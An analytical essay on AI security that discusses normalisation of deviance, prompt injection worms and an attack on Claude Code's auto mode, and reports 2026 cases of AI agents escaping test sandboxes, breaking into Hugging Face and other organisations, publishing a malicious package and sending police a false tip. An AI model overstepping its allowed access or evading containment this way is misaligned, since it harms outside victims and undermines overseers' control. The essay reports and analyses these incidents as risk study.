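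Old systems are the hardest part of the problem. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay by astrangeattractor, points out that organisations may not adopt verified code even once it exists. Better AI could remove the technical obstacles sooner than the organisational ones. The owners of websites on PHP 5.4 to 8.1 had a strong reason to move to a supported version in October, but fewer than 3% visibly did so within two weeks. Moving can mean rewriting parts of the website, which AI can make cheaper, but only if somebody still looks after the site. The number of websites on unsupported versions is about to grow, because PHP 8.2 will receive no more security fixes after 31 December 2026. Nearly a week after the October release, only about half of the services running PHP 8.2 had installed the fix.

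## Whether practice changes before a disaster

Most owners of old PHP websites made no visible changes in October, despite warnings reported around the world. Companies may treat AI agents the same way. Willison (2025) asked that December whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it had done real economic harm. With older software, breaches sped up the adoption of fixes that already existed, which gives some support to a pessimistic answer. Supporting a more hopeful answer would require examples of people acting on a less harmful warning.

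### The Challenger comparison

The best-known explanation of why organisations ignore warnings comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite a known fault. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for this erosion, but those shuttles returned safely, and the erosion "became the new baseline", as Security Decision Science's *Normalization of Deviance* summarises Vaughan's account. Officials kept approving flights until Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board (Wright, 2025, *Normalization of Deviance*).

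Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) quotes her definition, in which people grow so used to breaking their own basic safety rules that they stop seeing it as a breach, though outsiders still do. This can happen without anyone deciding to be reckless. For example, a company gives an engineer temporary administrator access, nothing bad happens, and the access becomes permanent. Each step looks reasonable to people who compare it only with the previous one.

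*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on his blog, Embrace The Red, applies the idea to AI. He argues that software should treat language models' output as untrusted because the models are unreliable. Companies let agents act on that output anyway, usually without trouble, and gradually stop checking it. Rehberger writes, in a passage Willison quotes, that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

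The comparison with Challenger understates AI's security risk because attackers, unlike a faulty O-ring, can choose to wait until developers relax and agents control more money. But it also understates how quickly AI developers can recover. NASA needed more than two years to redesign the joints and fly again, while AI developers release new models every few months and can correct a mistake much sooner if they notice it.

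### When someone else bears the loss

A company can also understand a risk and have good financial reasons to ignore it. Suppose a safeguard for a mail assistant costs $1 million a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of a leak that would do $100 million of damage. The safeguard prevents an average of $2 million of damage a year, so it is worth having. But if customers would bear three quarters of the damage, the company would be spending $1 million a year to save itself an average of $500,000.

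Competition adds to the problem because safeguards take time and money. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A rival without such monitoring saves that expense and may release its model first.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes between one company slowing down and the whole industry slowing down. Anthropic says it can slow itself down alone, but that preventing a race to the bottom requires coordination between governments and industry. Some of its leaders signed a letter calling for such coordination. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed or paused some of their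 work, "but neither is stopping."

The remedy depends on why companies tolerate the danger. If they have merely become used to it, a frightening near miss could be enough to change their behaviour. But if they understand the danger and tolerate it because the losses would fall on others, they would learn nothing new from a near miss, and even a disaster would change little unless courts, insurers or customers made them bear more of those losses.

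### Willison's prediction and the quiet years

*LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026) predicted that the normalisation of deviance would lead to a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. Willison counted himself among the people at fault, because he runs coding agents with almost complete control of his computer and feels a little safer each time they don't wipe it. The worst case he described was a worm that would use prompt injection to take over a programmer's agent, then spread to other programmers by adding itself to the software packages that the programmer publishes.

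Willison also admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that none had happened. On 20 May he wrote that "we still haven't seen" the disaster. In July he described a worm that Håkon Måløy had demonstrated in Microsoft Word. Hidden instructions in one document could make Word's AI assistant copy them into the next document it helped to write. Microsoft had been given 144 days to prepare a fix but still had none for the whole class of attack. But Måløy's worm was a demonstration, and the real attack on Cline did little harm. The October theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is the obvious candidate for the predicted disaster, but whether it qualifies depends on its cause.

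A forecast that someone renews every six months can never be proved wrong for good, so its failures should count against it. To calculate how much, suppose someone starts by thinking two views of the danger are equally likely. A major loss occurs in 30% of years on the high-risk view and in 5% on the low-risk view. These percentages are invented, but the method works with any others.

The high-risk view gives three quiet years in a row a probability of 0.70³, or 0.343. The low-risk view gives them 0.95³, or 0.857. The probability that the high-risk view is right then falls from 50% to

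0.343 / (0.343 + 0.857) ≈ 29%

So people are right to take some comfort from quiet years, but the chance of a major loss in the next year, averaged over both views, has fallen only from 17.5% to about 12%.

If a major loss then occurs, the high-risk view recovers sharply, because it made such a loss six times as likely:

(0.29 × 0.30) / (0.29 × 0.30 + 0.71 × 0.05) ≈ 71%

With these numbers, one major loss outweighs the evidence from almost six years without one. That still leaves a 29% chance that the risk is low and the loss was bad luck.

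The calculation treats every year alike, although companies had few agents that could be attacked at first. The first widely used browser and coding agents appeared only in early 2025. If one tenth as many systems were exposed in the first year as in the third, and three tenths as many in the second, and the risk rose in proportion, the chance of a major loss in the three years would be 3%, 9% and 30% under the high-risk view and 0.5%, 1.5% and 5% under the low-risk view. After three years without a major loss, the probability that the high-risk view is correct would then be 40% instead of 29%. A major loss in a later year with as many exposed systems as the third would raise it to 80%.

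Attackers also need time to learn. Criminals took about ten years to make wide use of SQL injection, so a quiet start would have been a poor guide to what followed. Failed attacks are better evidence of security than quiet years because someone was trying. The 6,000 emails that failed to get a secret out of an AI assistant should therefore reassure people more than a year in which perhaps no capable criminal tried.

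A quiet year can even raise the estimated risk if it includes a near miss. Suppose serious near misses are twice as likely on the high-risk view, whether or not a major loss occurs. After the first three quiet years, a fourth with a near miss but no major loss would raise the probability of the high-risk view from 29% to about 37%. NASA's shuttle flights with damaged seals were near misses of this kind. Their safe return was evidence that the shuttle could survive some seal erosion, but the erosion was also evidence that the joint didn't work as designed.

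### The intrusions of 2026

AI companies had several near misses in 2026, when their models entered real outside systems during tests. In the most serious case, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with the usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for solutions to their test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

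The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how many warnings came first.

| 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not yet know of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
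| 5 July | Someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service that the agents used | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the day after testing resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The decision of 27 June looks like normalisation of deviance, since staff saw agents going beyond their task and let them continue. The failure in May looks more like poor communication, because the people who could have acted on the warning had only some of the information. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not connected it to these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more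 than a day before the break-in.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package repository removed it.

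At first, Anthropic explained these cases mainly as operational failures, because Claude had said it believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's statements. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now blames the model's biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open internet connection. It had also found a fourth intrusion, from January, that its first search had missed.

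Meta has also said that one of its models hacked a real system during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

These cases weaken the argument from quiet years, because they show that intrusions can go unnoticed. Anthropic discovered the January intrusion only in August, and the two victims it could reach in July had not noticed anything. A theft of hundreds of millions of dollars would be harder to overlook, so the argument is stronger for large financial losses than for intrusions in general.

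The cases also show that AI security failures can harm outsiders. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in January the model gained administrator access to the machine of an outsider who had never agreed to take part in a test, and viewed one person's private information. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that criminal complaints from victims could lead to prosecutions of AI companies, which would make the companies bear some of the consequences.

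Some security specialists think the laboratories made too much of all this. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, says in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* that his team saw an agent break out in 2019, and accuses the laboratories of "fear-mongering." In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security vendor Sophos, McKerchar sees mainly a failure of containment and thinks long-established security practices still decide the outcome. If they are right, the remedies were available, which supports the growing-pains view. But it also means some of the best-funded AI companies in the world applied those remedies only after repeating other people's mistakes.

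### What the laboratories changed

The laboratories then changed their practice quickly, although nobody had suffered a catastrophic loss. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious records. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a system that blocks an escape attempt before the model's request runs. Outside testers must now verify that a test environment is sealed, tell the model which systems are off limits and monitor it continuously.

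OpenAI paused one stage of training for its next models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Staff now had to stop any activity that triggered one of the most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The Hugging Face intrusion was part of the reason, but OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had also subpoenaed the company over the intrusion.

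The new rules were soon tested. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. One reply was that the capital of France is Paris. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run didn't stop automatically, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

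So the first fixes had been incomplete, and the response took much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set for severe alerts. But OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, even though the incident had harmed nobody. In June, by contrast, its staff had let a test continue after agents had used an internal service to move through the network. This difference is the clearest evidence that a near miss can change what an organisation considers normal.

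During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack the few connections that remained for purposes such as logging in and recording data. The agents found weaknesses that gave some internet access in almost all of those services, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. Training resumed in October without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of its strongest models now attack the containment continuously, and that the company has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

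Anthropic widened its search beyond hacking tests and found milder cases. On 18 July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working on example tasks. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. When it tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases, they stopped every one, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the tools would stop new workarounds, because the test covered only known cases.

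Anthropic had also acted before it knew of any intrusion. In April its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met strict security targets by early summer. This is evidence that practice can change before a disaster, though the company concedes that it overlooked its evaluations, where the intrusions occurred.

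### Companies that only use AI

Few of these changes reached the laboratories' customers. Anthropic's rules for outside testers don't apply to companies that use its models with the normal safeguards, because an ordinary customer was much less exposed to this particular failure. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in such a test more than a hundredfold. But nobody had deceived the models in these tests, so better containment during testing does little to protect a company whose agent reads a malicious email.

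Customers also can't copy the simplest measure, which is to disconnect the model from the internet. A laboratory can train a model on a stored copy of the web, but a mail assistant needs a connection to send mail. Companies would have to restrict each agent according to its job, which takes more work.

Anthropic moved a popular product towards less human supervision in August, when it made auto mode the default in most Claude Code plans. It was tightening its own tests at the same time. Within two weeks, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Claude Code downloaded an archive and then ran a harmful file from it without noticing. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

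Willison agrees with Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in an isolated environment, restrict their network access and keep passwords and keys out of their reach. The laboratories adopted similar measures for their own tests that summer. Their customers mostly have to set up these protections themselves, and their incentives to do so have hardly changed because they lost nothing in the intrusions.

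Many companies don't know which of their programs contain agents. Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security company Bugcrowd, says in Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* that tools companies approved long ago have since "magically got AI turned on." The security industry has warned for more than a year that such agents could act as insider threats. OpenAI could pause its most capable models because it knew where they were running, but a company that doesn't know which of its programs contain agents would first have to make a list of them.

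## What AI security failures have cost

As far as is known, the AI laboratories' runaway tests did little financial damage. But on 29 October 2026 hackers stole crypto worth about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, more than four times the previous record for a crypto theft. They reached the crypto partly through an AI tool that Binance had set up for its own staff.

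### From a tampered download to the wallets

The attack on Binance began in June, when an engineer on the team that builds and runs its wallets searched the web for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other programs. The attackers had advertised their version, so it appeared above the real one in the search results, according to a source in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance's security team noticed the problem, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who worked with him.

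In September a supposed project director contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, through a genuine recruitment site. The Free Press Journal's *How Did Binance Get Hacked?* describes the two interviews that followed. In a live video call, someone posing as a human resources manager shared a social media account full of personal photographs to win his trust. The invented company's fake chief executive then told him to download a programming assignment onto his work computer. Malicious code in the assignment replaced part of a legitimate developer tool, contacted the attackers' server and erased its own traces. Binance's security software didn't detect it.

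On 20 October the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers, including the one from June. The Block (2026) reports that on one of these computers the attackers found a permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

Nine days later, the attackers deployed their own container and used a script to reach the service that signs Binance's transfers. A crypto transfer is valid only if it is signed with the wallet's secret key. The attackers could get the service to sign with those keys, so they didn't need to steal them. Within four minutes they had moved 233 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets, and they then took bitcoin and other currencies.

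Binance stopped withdrawals, but the theft continued for almost four hours. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) explains why. Ethereum, one of the networks involved, lets an account give some of its powers to a program on the blockchain. The attackers had used the signing service to give themselves such powers over Binance's wallets, and Binance could not revoke them by changing its own withdrawal system. Binance also divides control of its keys among several parties to prevent misuse by any one person, so nobody could quickly cancel the attackers' powers alone. Binance had to create a special procedure, which it completed shortly after midnight UTC.

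Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion stolen, leaving a loss of roughly $3.5 billion, which the company covered with its own money. By 31 October it had replaced 98% of the affected assets and was buying the rest, which were tokens that few people trade. The Block's *Binance* (2026) puts the stolen total at about 4.4% of the exchange's holdings and reports that Binance needed no outside loan. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea rejects the accusation.

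### Which steps needed AI

Early accounts of the Binance hack did not point to AI. Binance's statement of 30 October, which appears in Report's *Binance estimates losses at $6.3B following 'security incident'* (2026), mentioned only an engineer's compromised laptop and unauthorised withdrawals. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at the firm Immunefi, told The National that there was no sign anyone had used AI. On 2 November, Roberts wrote in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (2026) that there was no evidence that AI agents had directly carried out the attack. Binance published its initial report the next day, and The National then reported that an internal AI tool had served as a "springboard".

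These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Magalhaes and Roberts were discussing whether the hackers had their own AI, while Binance reported that the hackers had misused the victim's AI. The published details of Binance's report still don't show that the hackers had AI of their own.

| Step | Known part of AI | Could it have worked without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| June: tampered installer | The engineer was looking for an AI coding tool | Yes, with any popular program as bait |
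| September: fake job interview | None | Yes, hackers have used this trick for years |
| 20 October: two more computers | The attackers went through an internal AI tool | Unknown |
| 29 October: theft | None | Yes, with stolen credentials and a script |

The attackers may have used AI in other steps too, such as writing the malicious code or making the interviewers more convincing. Roberts thinks the speed of the theft suggests that AI at least helped the hackers improve their methods. Speed is weak evidence, because a script prepared in advance can also empty a wallet in minutes without AI.

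The step on 20 October matters most for the dispute about AI security, and Binance has disclosed less about it than about any other step. Mynavi News points out that the company didn't explain which function of the AI tool the attackers abused. At least three explanations fit what Binance has published.

The tool may have had too much access. If it could run commands on several engineers' computers, anyone who controlled one engineer's account could have used it to run commands on the others' computers. The model could have worked as its designers intended throughout, so resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference. Stricter permissions would have prevented such an attack.

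The attackers may instead have used indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in a document or piece of code that the tool read while working for the wallet engineers. That would make the Binance attack the costliest example of the weakness central to the structural view. Or the tool may have had an ordinary software flaw unrelated to its language model.

Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This fits the first explanation slightly better, but a careful company would do the same under any of the three. The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used* reports that independent security firms will review the findings. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether the theft supports the strict structural view until someone publishes what the tool did.

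### How each side can read the theft

Supporters of the growing-pains view can point out that most of the chain has familiar remedies. Staff shouldn't run a stranger's code on a computer that can reach important systems. Permission to start programs on the company's servers shouldn't stay on a laptop for long, and a transfer outside the normal process should need a second approval that can't be given from any engineer's computer. The signing service was itself a confused deputy, and that failure didn't depend on a language model.

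Large crypto thefts also predate AI agents. The exchange Mt. Gox lost most of its bitcoin and shut down in 2014, and hackers took about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, when agents were only beginning to reach the market. On this reading, Binance had an old problem, and the AI tool was one more internal system the company had failed to isolate.

A critic of fast adoption can accept all of this and still see the theft as a warning. In September the attackers controlled the computer of an engineer who, as far as the published accounts show, had no direct access to the wallets. The AI tool helped them reach the people who did. Companies introduce such tools to connect people, documents and systems that used to be separate, and attackers benefit from the same connections. The critic's argument doesn't depend on prompt injection, only on Binance having given the tool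 more access than its protections could handle.

Binance also had unusually good reasons to be careful. It knew that North Korean hackers were targeting it, and it couldn't pass a loss on to its customers without risking its business. It says it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each was a separate attempt, Binance stopped 57 out of 58, or 98%, and still lost billions. Making companies bear their own losses is one obvious remedy for carelessness with AI, but it wasn't enough to prevent this loss. One case can't show how much worse things would have been at a company with less to lose.

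Willison told The Economist in 2025 that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to the lethal trifecta, and he later forecast a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents. The Binance theft is large enough to fit that forecast, but the forecast was about the normalisation of deviance, and Binance has not said publicly whether its staff knew of the tool's weaknesses and tolerated them. The theft should therefore raise the estimated risk from prompt injection much less than a theft with a known cause would, even though years without a major incident had lowered that estimate.

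Nobody has publicly traced a large financial loss mainly to prompt injection. Resilience (2026), a cyber insurer for large and medium-sized businesses, reports no losses from prompt injection, attacks on models or misuse of AI agents in the first half of 2026. Resilience is only one insurer, its figures stop four months before the Binance theft, and it can record a prompt injection only if an investigator recognises it. Still, if such attacks had been costing ordinary companies a lot of money, a specialist insurer should have seen at least a few.

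### The breaches of October 2026

Binance was one of many victims that month, which security specialists began to call "Black October". Reuters asked 16 companies, mostly firms that investigate break-ins, what they had seen. Most reported large increases, many between 30% and 100%, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

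| Firm | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | Average for 2026 |
| Kroll | 72% more incidents | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | 60% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | 41% more incidents, but no more severe ones | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more incidents | October 2025 |
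| Sophos and Huntress | No change | October 2025 |

Some other firms gave figures for requests, which are harder to interpret. GuidePoint Security had five times as many calls from regular customers, and Wiz had three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. The PHP flaws became public on 21 October, so some callers may have feared a breach that hadn't happened. Firms without spare staff turned victims away, and Sygnia rejected as many on 29 October as in the whole first half of the year. A company that is turned away will call another firm, so several firms can count the same breach as a request. Counts of completed investigations can be too low, because they leave out the cases that firms at full capacity turn down.

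Some firms disagreed. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Reuters that minor intrusions were rising sharply while severe incidents stayed level, and he was wary of claims that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. If he is right, AI may be making simple attacks easier without yet making difficult ones much more common. Sophos had no more incidents than a year earlier, but its billable hours rose 23%, so each incident took more work on average. All these firms earn money from break-ins, so the ones that reported flat figures did so against their commercial interest.

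Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Numbers like these always fluctuate, so it is worth checking whether chance could explain the difference.

Suppose the real rate of incidents had not changed and each incident happened independently of the others. Each of the 153 incidents would then have been equally likely to fall in May or in October, as if someone had tossed a coin for it. On average October would get 76.5 of them, with a standard deviation of

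½ × √153 ≈ 6.2

The actual number, 105, is 28.5 above the average, or about 4.6 standard deviations. A difference that large, in either direction, would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

Incidents aren't fully independent, however, since attackers can use one flaw against many companies in the same week. If incidents came in groups of four, there would be only about 38 independent events, and the difference would be 2.3 standard deviations, which chance produces about once in 50 tries. The increases at most of the firms Reuters asked make chance an even less likely explanation, so something probably did change between May and October.

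The calculation doesn't show what changed. Marsh may have had more clients in October, or its clients may have reported minor incidents because the news had alarmed them. Late May could also have been unusually quiet. The PHP flaws appeared in the middle of Marsh's October fortnight, but even they are hard to classify. An AI agent found the first one, but a security company was using it, and some of the people who then exploited the flaws may not have used AI.

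Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber insurance work in the United States and Canada, said the firm could attribute "a significant number" of the incidents to AI. She gave no figure, and based the claim on signs that attackers were using AI tools to find weaknesses. She also said organisations were taking longer to contain attacks.

More direct evidence that criminals use AI came in November, when the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI-powered hacking program that attackers have used since at least August. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Firms Turn Down Work As Breeches Jump 100%* (2026) reports that in some intrusions it got them privileged access to a company's systems in less than three hours. This supports Venables's prediction that AI would let attackers reach weak spots they hadn't had time to exploit before. But nobody has published the share of October's break-ins that involved ARTEX or anything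 like it. To estimate AI's effect, investigators would have to look for traces of it in each case, or check whether attacks that AI makes easier grew faster than other attacks.

### What insurance claims show

Insurers have better records than most, because a claim involves a real loss that somebody has to document. In Japan, Tokio Marine received three times as many notifications of cyber claims as usual in October. Sompo's claims ran at 2.5 times the average for the year to September, according to The Straits Times' *AI-fuelled cyberattacks drive claims surge at Japan insurers* (2026). Both companies suffered little financially. Tokio Marine still expected its losses to stay within its annual plan's assumptions and its cyber business to make a profit. A notification means only that a customer may have a claim, and most policies limit the payout to between 100 million yen (about $630,000)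 and several hundred million yen.

Over the longer period from 2022 to 2025, the overall frequency of insurance claims stayed relatively stable, according to *Viewpoint* (Woods, 2026), an article on AI and cybercrime by a researcher at the American insurer Coalition. ChatGPT appeared during those years, and hundreds of millions of people, including criminals, began to use AI. Either AI didn't help attackers much in that period, or companies' defences improved about as fast as the attacks. Either explanation would support the growing-pains view, although both cover only those years and not October 2026.

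Email was the exception. Coalition's claims for business email compromise, in which criminals break into a customer's mailbox, were up 30% in late 2025, and the increase continued in 2026. Woods thinks AI contributed, because it can now write the phishing messages, steal the passwords and search the mailbox for valuable information, all of which used to take people a lot of time. His example, an AI phishing service called EvilTokens, emerged only in February 2026, so it can help explain the later increase but not its start.

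Coalition (2026) published more detailed figures for all of 2025. The last column, an insurer's cost per policy, is the frequency of claims multiplied by the average loss, which are the other two columns.

| Type of claim | Frequency, change from 2024 | Average loss, change from 2024 | Cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cyber claims | +3% | −19%, to $116,000 | −17% |
| Mailbox break-ins | +15% | −28%, to $27,000 | −17% |
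| Fraudulent transfers | −18% | −14%, to $141,000 | −29% |

Criminals broke into more mailboxes but did less damage on average once inside. There were fewer fraudulent transfers, even though about half of them began with a mailbox break-in. Coalition attributes this to its customers getting better at limiting the damage. Without a cure, this is how security practice would catch up, with more attacks but smaller losses. However, Coalition sells services meant to produce such improvements, so it has reason to prefer this explanation.

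Another insurer, At-Bay, had a worse year. Its claims became 7% more frequent in 2025 and the average loss reached a record $221,000, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (2026). Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, was the costliest type. Attackers got in through remote access services, such as the virtual private networks that let employees work from home, in 87% of ransomware claims, and retiring or repairing these services is ordinary security work.

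Attacks that exploit human error, such as phishing, caused 85.3% of Resilience's losses in the first half of 2026, up from 17.7% in the first half of 2024. The company takes this as a sign that AI is making these attacks more effective. But a few expensive cases can change shares of losses a lot. Ransomware made up only 5.8% of Resilience's claims but 73% of its losses, so the average ransomware claim cost about 44 times as much as the average claim of any other kind. The share caused by human error could have jumped even if AI played no part, for example if ransomware gangs used phishing to breach two or three of their largest victims in 2026 but not in 2024.

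### Losses that nobody records under AI

Most insurers can't measure the cost of AI failures because they organise their records by type of policy, so a theft through an AI agent would appear as a cyber or crime claim. The insurer Allianz Commercial published a report on the problem in November. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), AI would not be among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers by Allianz's count, although company managers ranked it as the second most serious business risk of 2026.

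Allianz thinks the managers are closer to the truth. Employees often use AI without approval or documentation, which makes it hard to trace its part in a loss, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). Michael Daum, who leads the company's work on AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg." He may be right, but missing records are poor evidence for large losses because they are equally compatible with small ones. Allianz also has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells insurance against such losses.

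The company proposes sorting AI losses by cause. A direct loss comes from an AI system's wrong decision or output, such as a driver-assistance system overlooking a car. A related loss involves AI in a wider business or legal failure, such as misleading investors about a product's AI. An accelerated loss is one in which AI helps a criminal. In 2024, for example, a fake video call led a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup to send criminals £20 million. A dependency loss becomes worse because a company can't work without its AI. For example, one retailer's warehouses had to go back to paper when a platform that included its AI forecasts failed.

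This is more useful than a single total, but it has no clear place for attacks on AI systems, the most important category for the dispute about AI security. If an email tricks a company's agent into paying a thief, the loss could count as direct, because the agent made a wrong decision, or as accelerated, because a criminal used AI to steal. The Binance theft would be just as hard to classify.

A single decision of this kind can greatly change the total. The FBI estimated that cybercrime involving AI cost Americans $893 million in 2025. The Binance theft affected seven times as much. Someone who includes it in a worldwide estimate for 2026 can report a very large increase in AI losses, while someone who leaves it out, because the decisive steps were ordinary hacking, may report a modest one. Both could be honest, so anyone who publishes such a total needs to say what it includes.

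The most quoted survey on the subject, by the consulting firm EY, has the same weakness. It found that 64% of companies with annual turnover above $1 billion had each lost more than $1 million to "AI failures". Help Net Security took the figure from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which uses it to support an argument about security. But a failure can be a wrong answer or an abandoned project as well as an attack, so the figure doesn't show how many of these companies lost money to attackers. The $1 million threshold is also only 0.1% of turnover for a company with $1 billion in turnover. The survey suggests that large companies often lose some money through AI, which is plausible but is little evidence of whether AI security is improving.

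Incident counts have grown more clearly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's yearly total, which Hinton cites, rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025. The number of people and companies using AI also grew quickly in those years, and journalists paid more attention to its failures. A 150% increase in two years would be alarming if AI use had stayed the same, but if use tripled, incidents grew more slowly than use, which could be a sign of progress.

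### Whether insurance pushes companies to improve

An insurer can reward customers for good security, refuse to cover bad security, or do neither. We can work out the effect on a company using the earlier example of a safeguard for a mail assistant, which costs $1 million a year and prevents an average of $2 million in damage. This time, we assume the company would have to pay for all the damage itself.

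If an insurer covers everything and charges all customers the same, the company saves nothing by installing the safeguard. If the insurer takes $1.5 million off the premium of each customer who has the safeguard, the company gains $500,000 a year by installing it. If the insurer refuses to cover AI, the company again bears the average loss of $2 million and gains $1 million by installing the safeguard, as long as it knows about the refusal. Insurance without discounts or conditions can therefore make security worse than no insurance.

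Until recently, insurance prices gave companies little reason to improve their security. Cyber insurance had been getting cheaper since early 2024 because insurers were competing for a limited number of customers, according to Marsh in PYMNTS's *Insurer Beazley Steps Back From Cyber Market as Attacks Surge*. Beazley, one of the largest cyber insurers, cut back its American business in 2025. Its chief underwriting officer said that claims were becoming more frequent and more expensive, and that he couldn't understand why the market wasn't reacting. Two of its main rivals, Chubb and AIG, kept their business steady or expanded it. Help Net Security's *What insurers expect from cyber risk in 2026* reported that cover was still plentiful and prices were still under pressure in January 2026.

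The surge in attacks may make careless companies pay more for insurance, but the forecast rise in premiums doesn't show that it will. The research company GlobalData expects worldwide cyber premiums to rise by 6.9% to $16.6 billion in 2026 and by 10% in 2027. Total premiums can also rise because companies buy more insurance at the same price, and Sompo says three times as many customers as usual have asked about extra cover. The market is small, too. The assets affected at Binance were worth 38% of the worldwide premiums forecast for this year.

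Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. Phillips (2026) reports in *Viewpoint*, an opinion piece on cyber insurance and AI, that more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to add AI exclusions to their policies, though not all have put them into effect. Depending on the wording, an insurer could refuse a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if the main cause was a human mistake that the policy normally covers. Other policies don't mention AI, so customers find out what is covered only after a loss.

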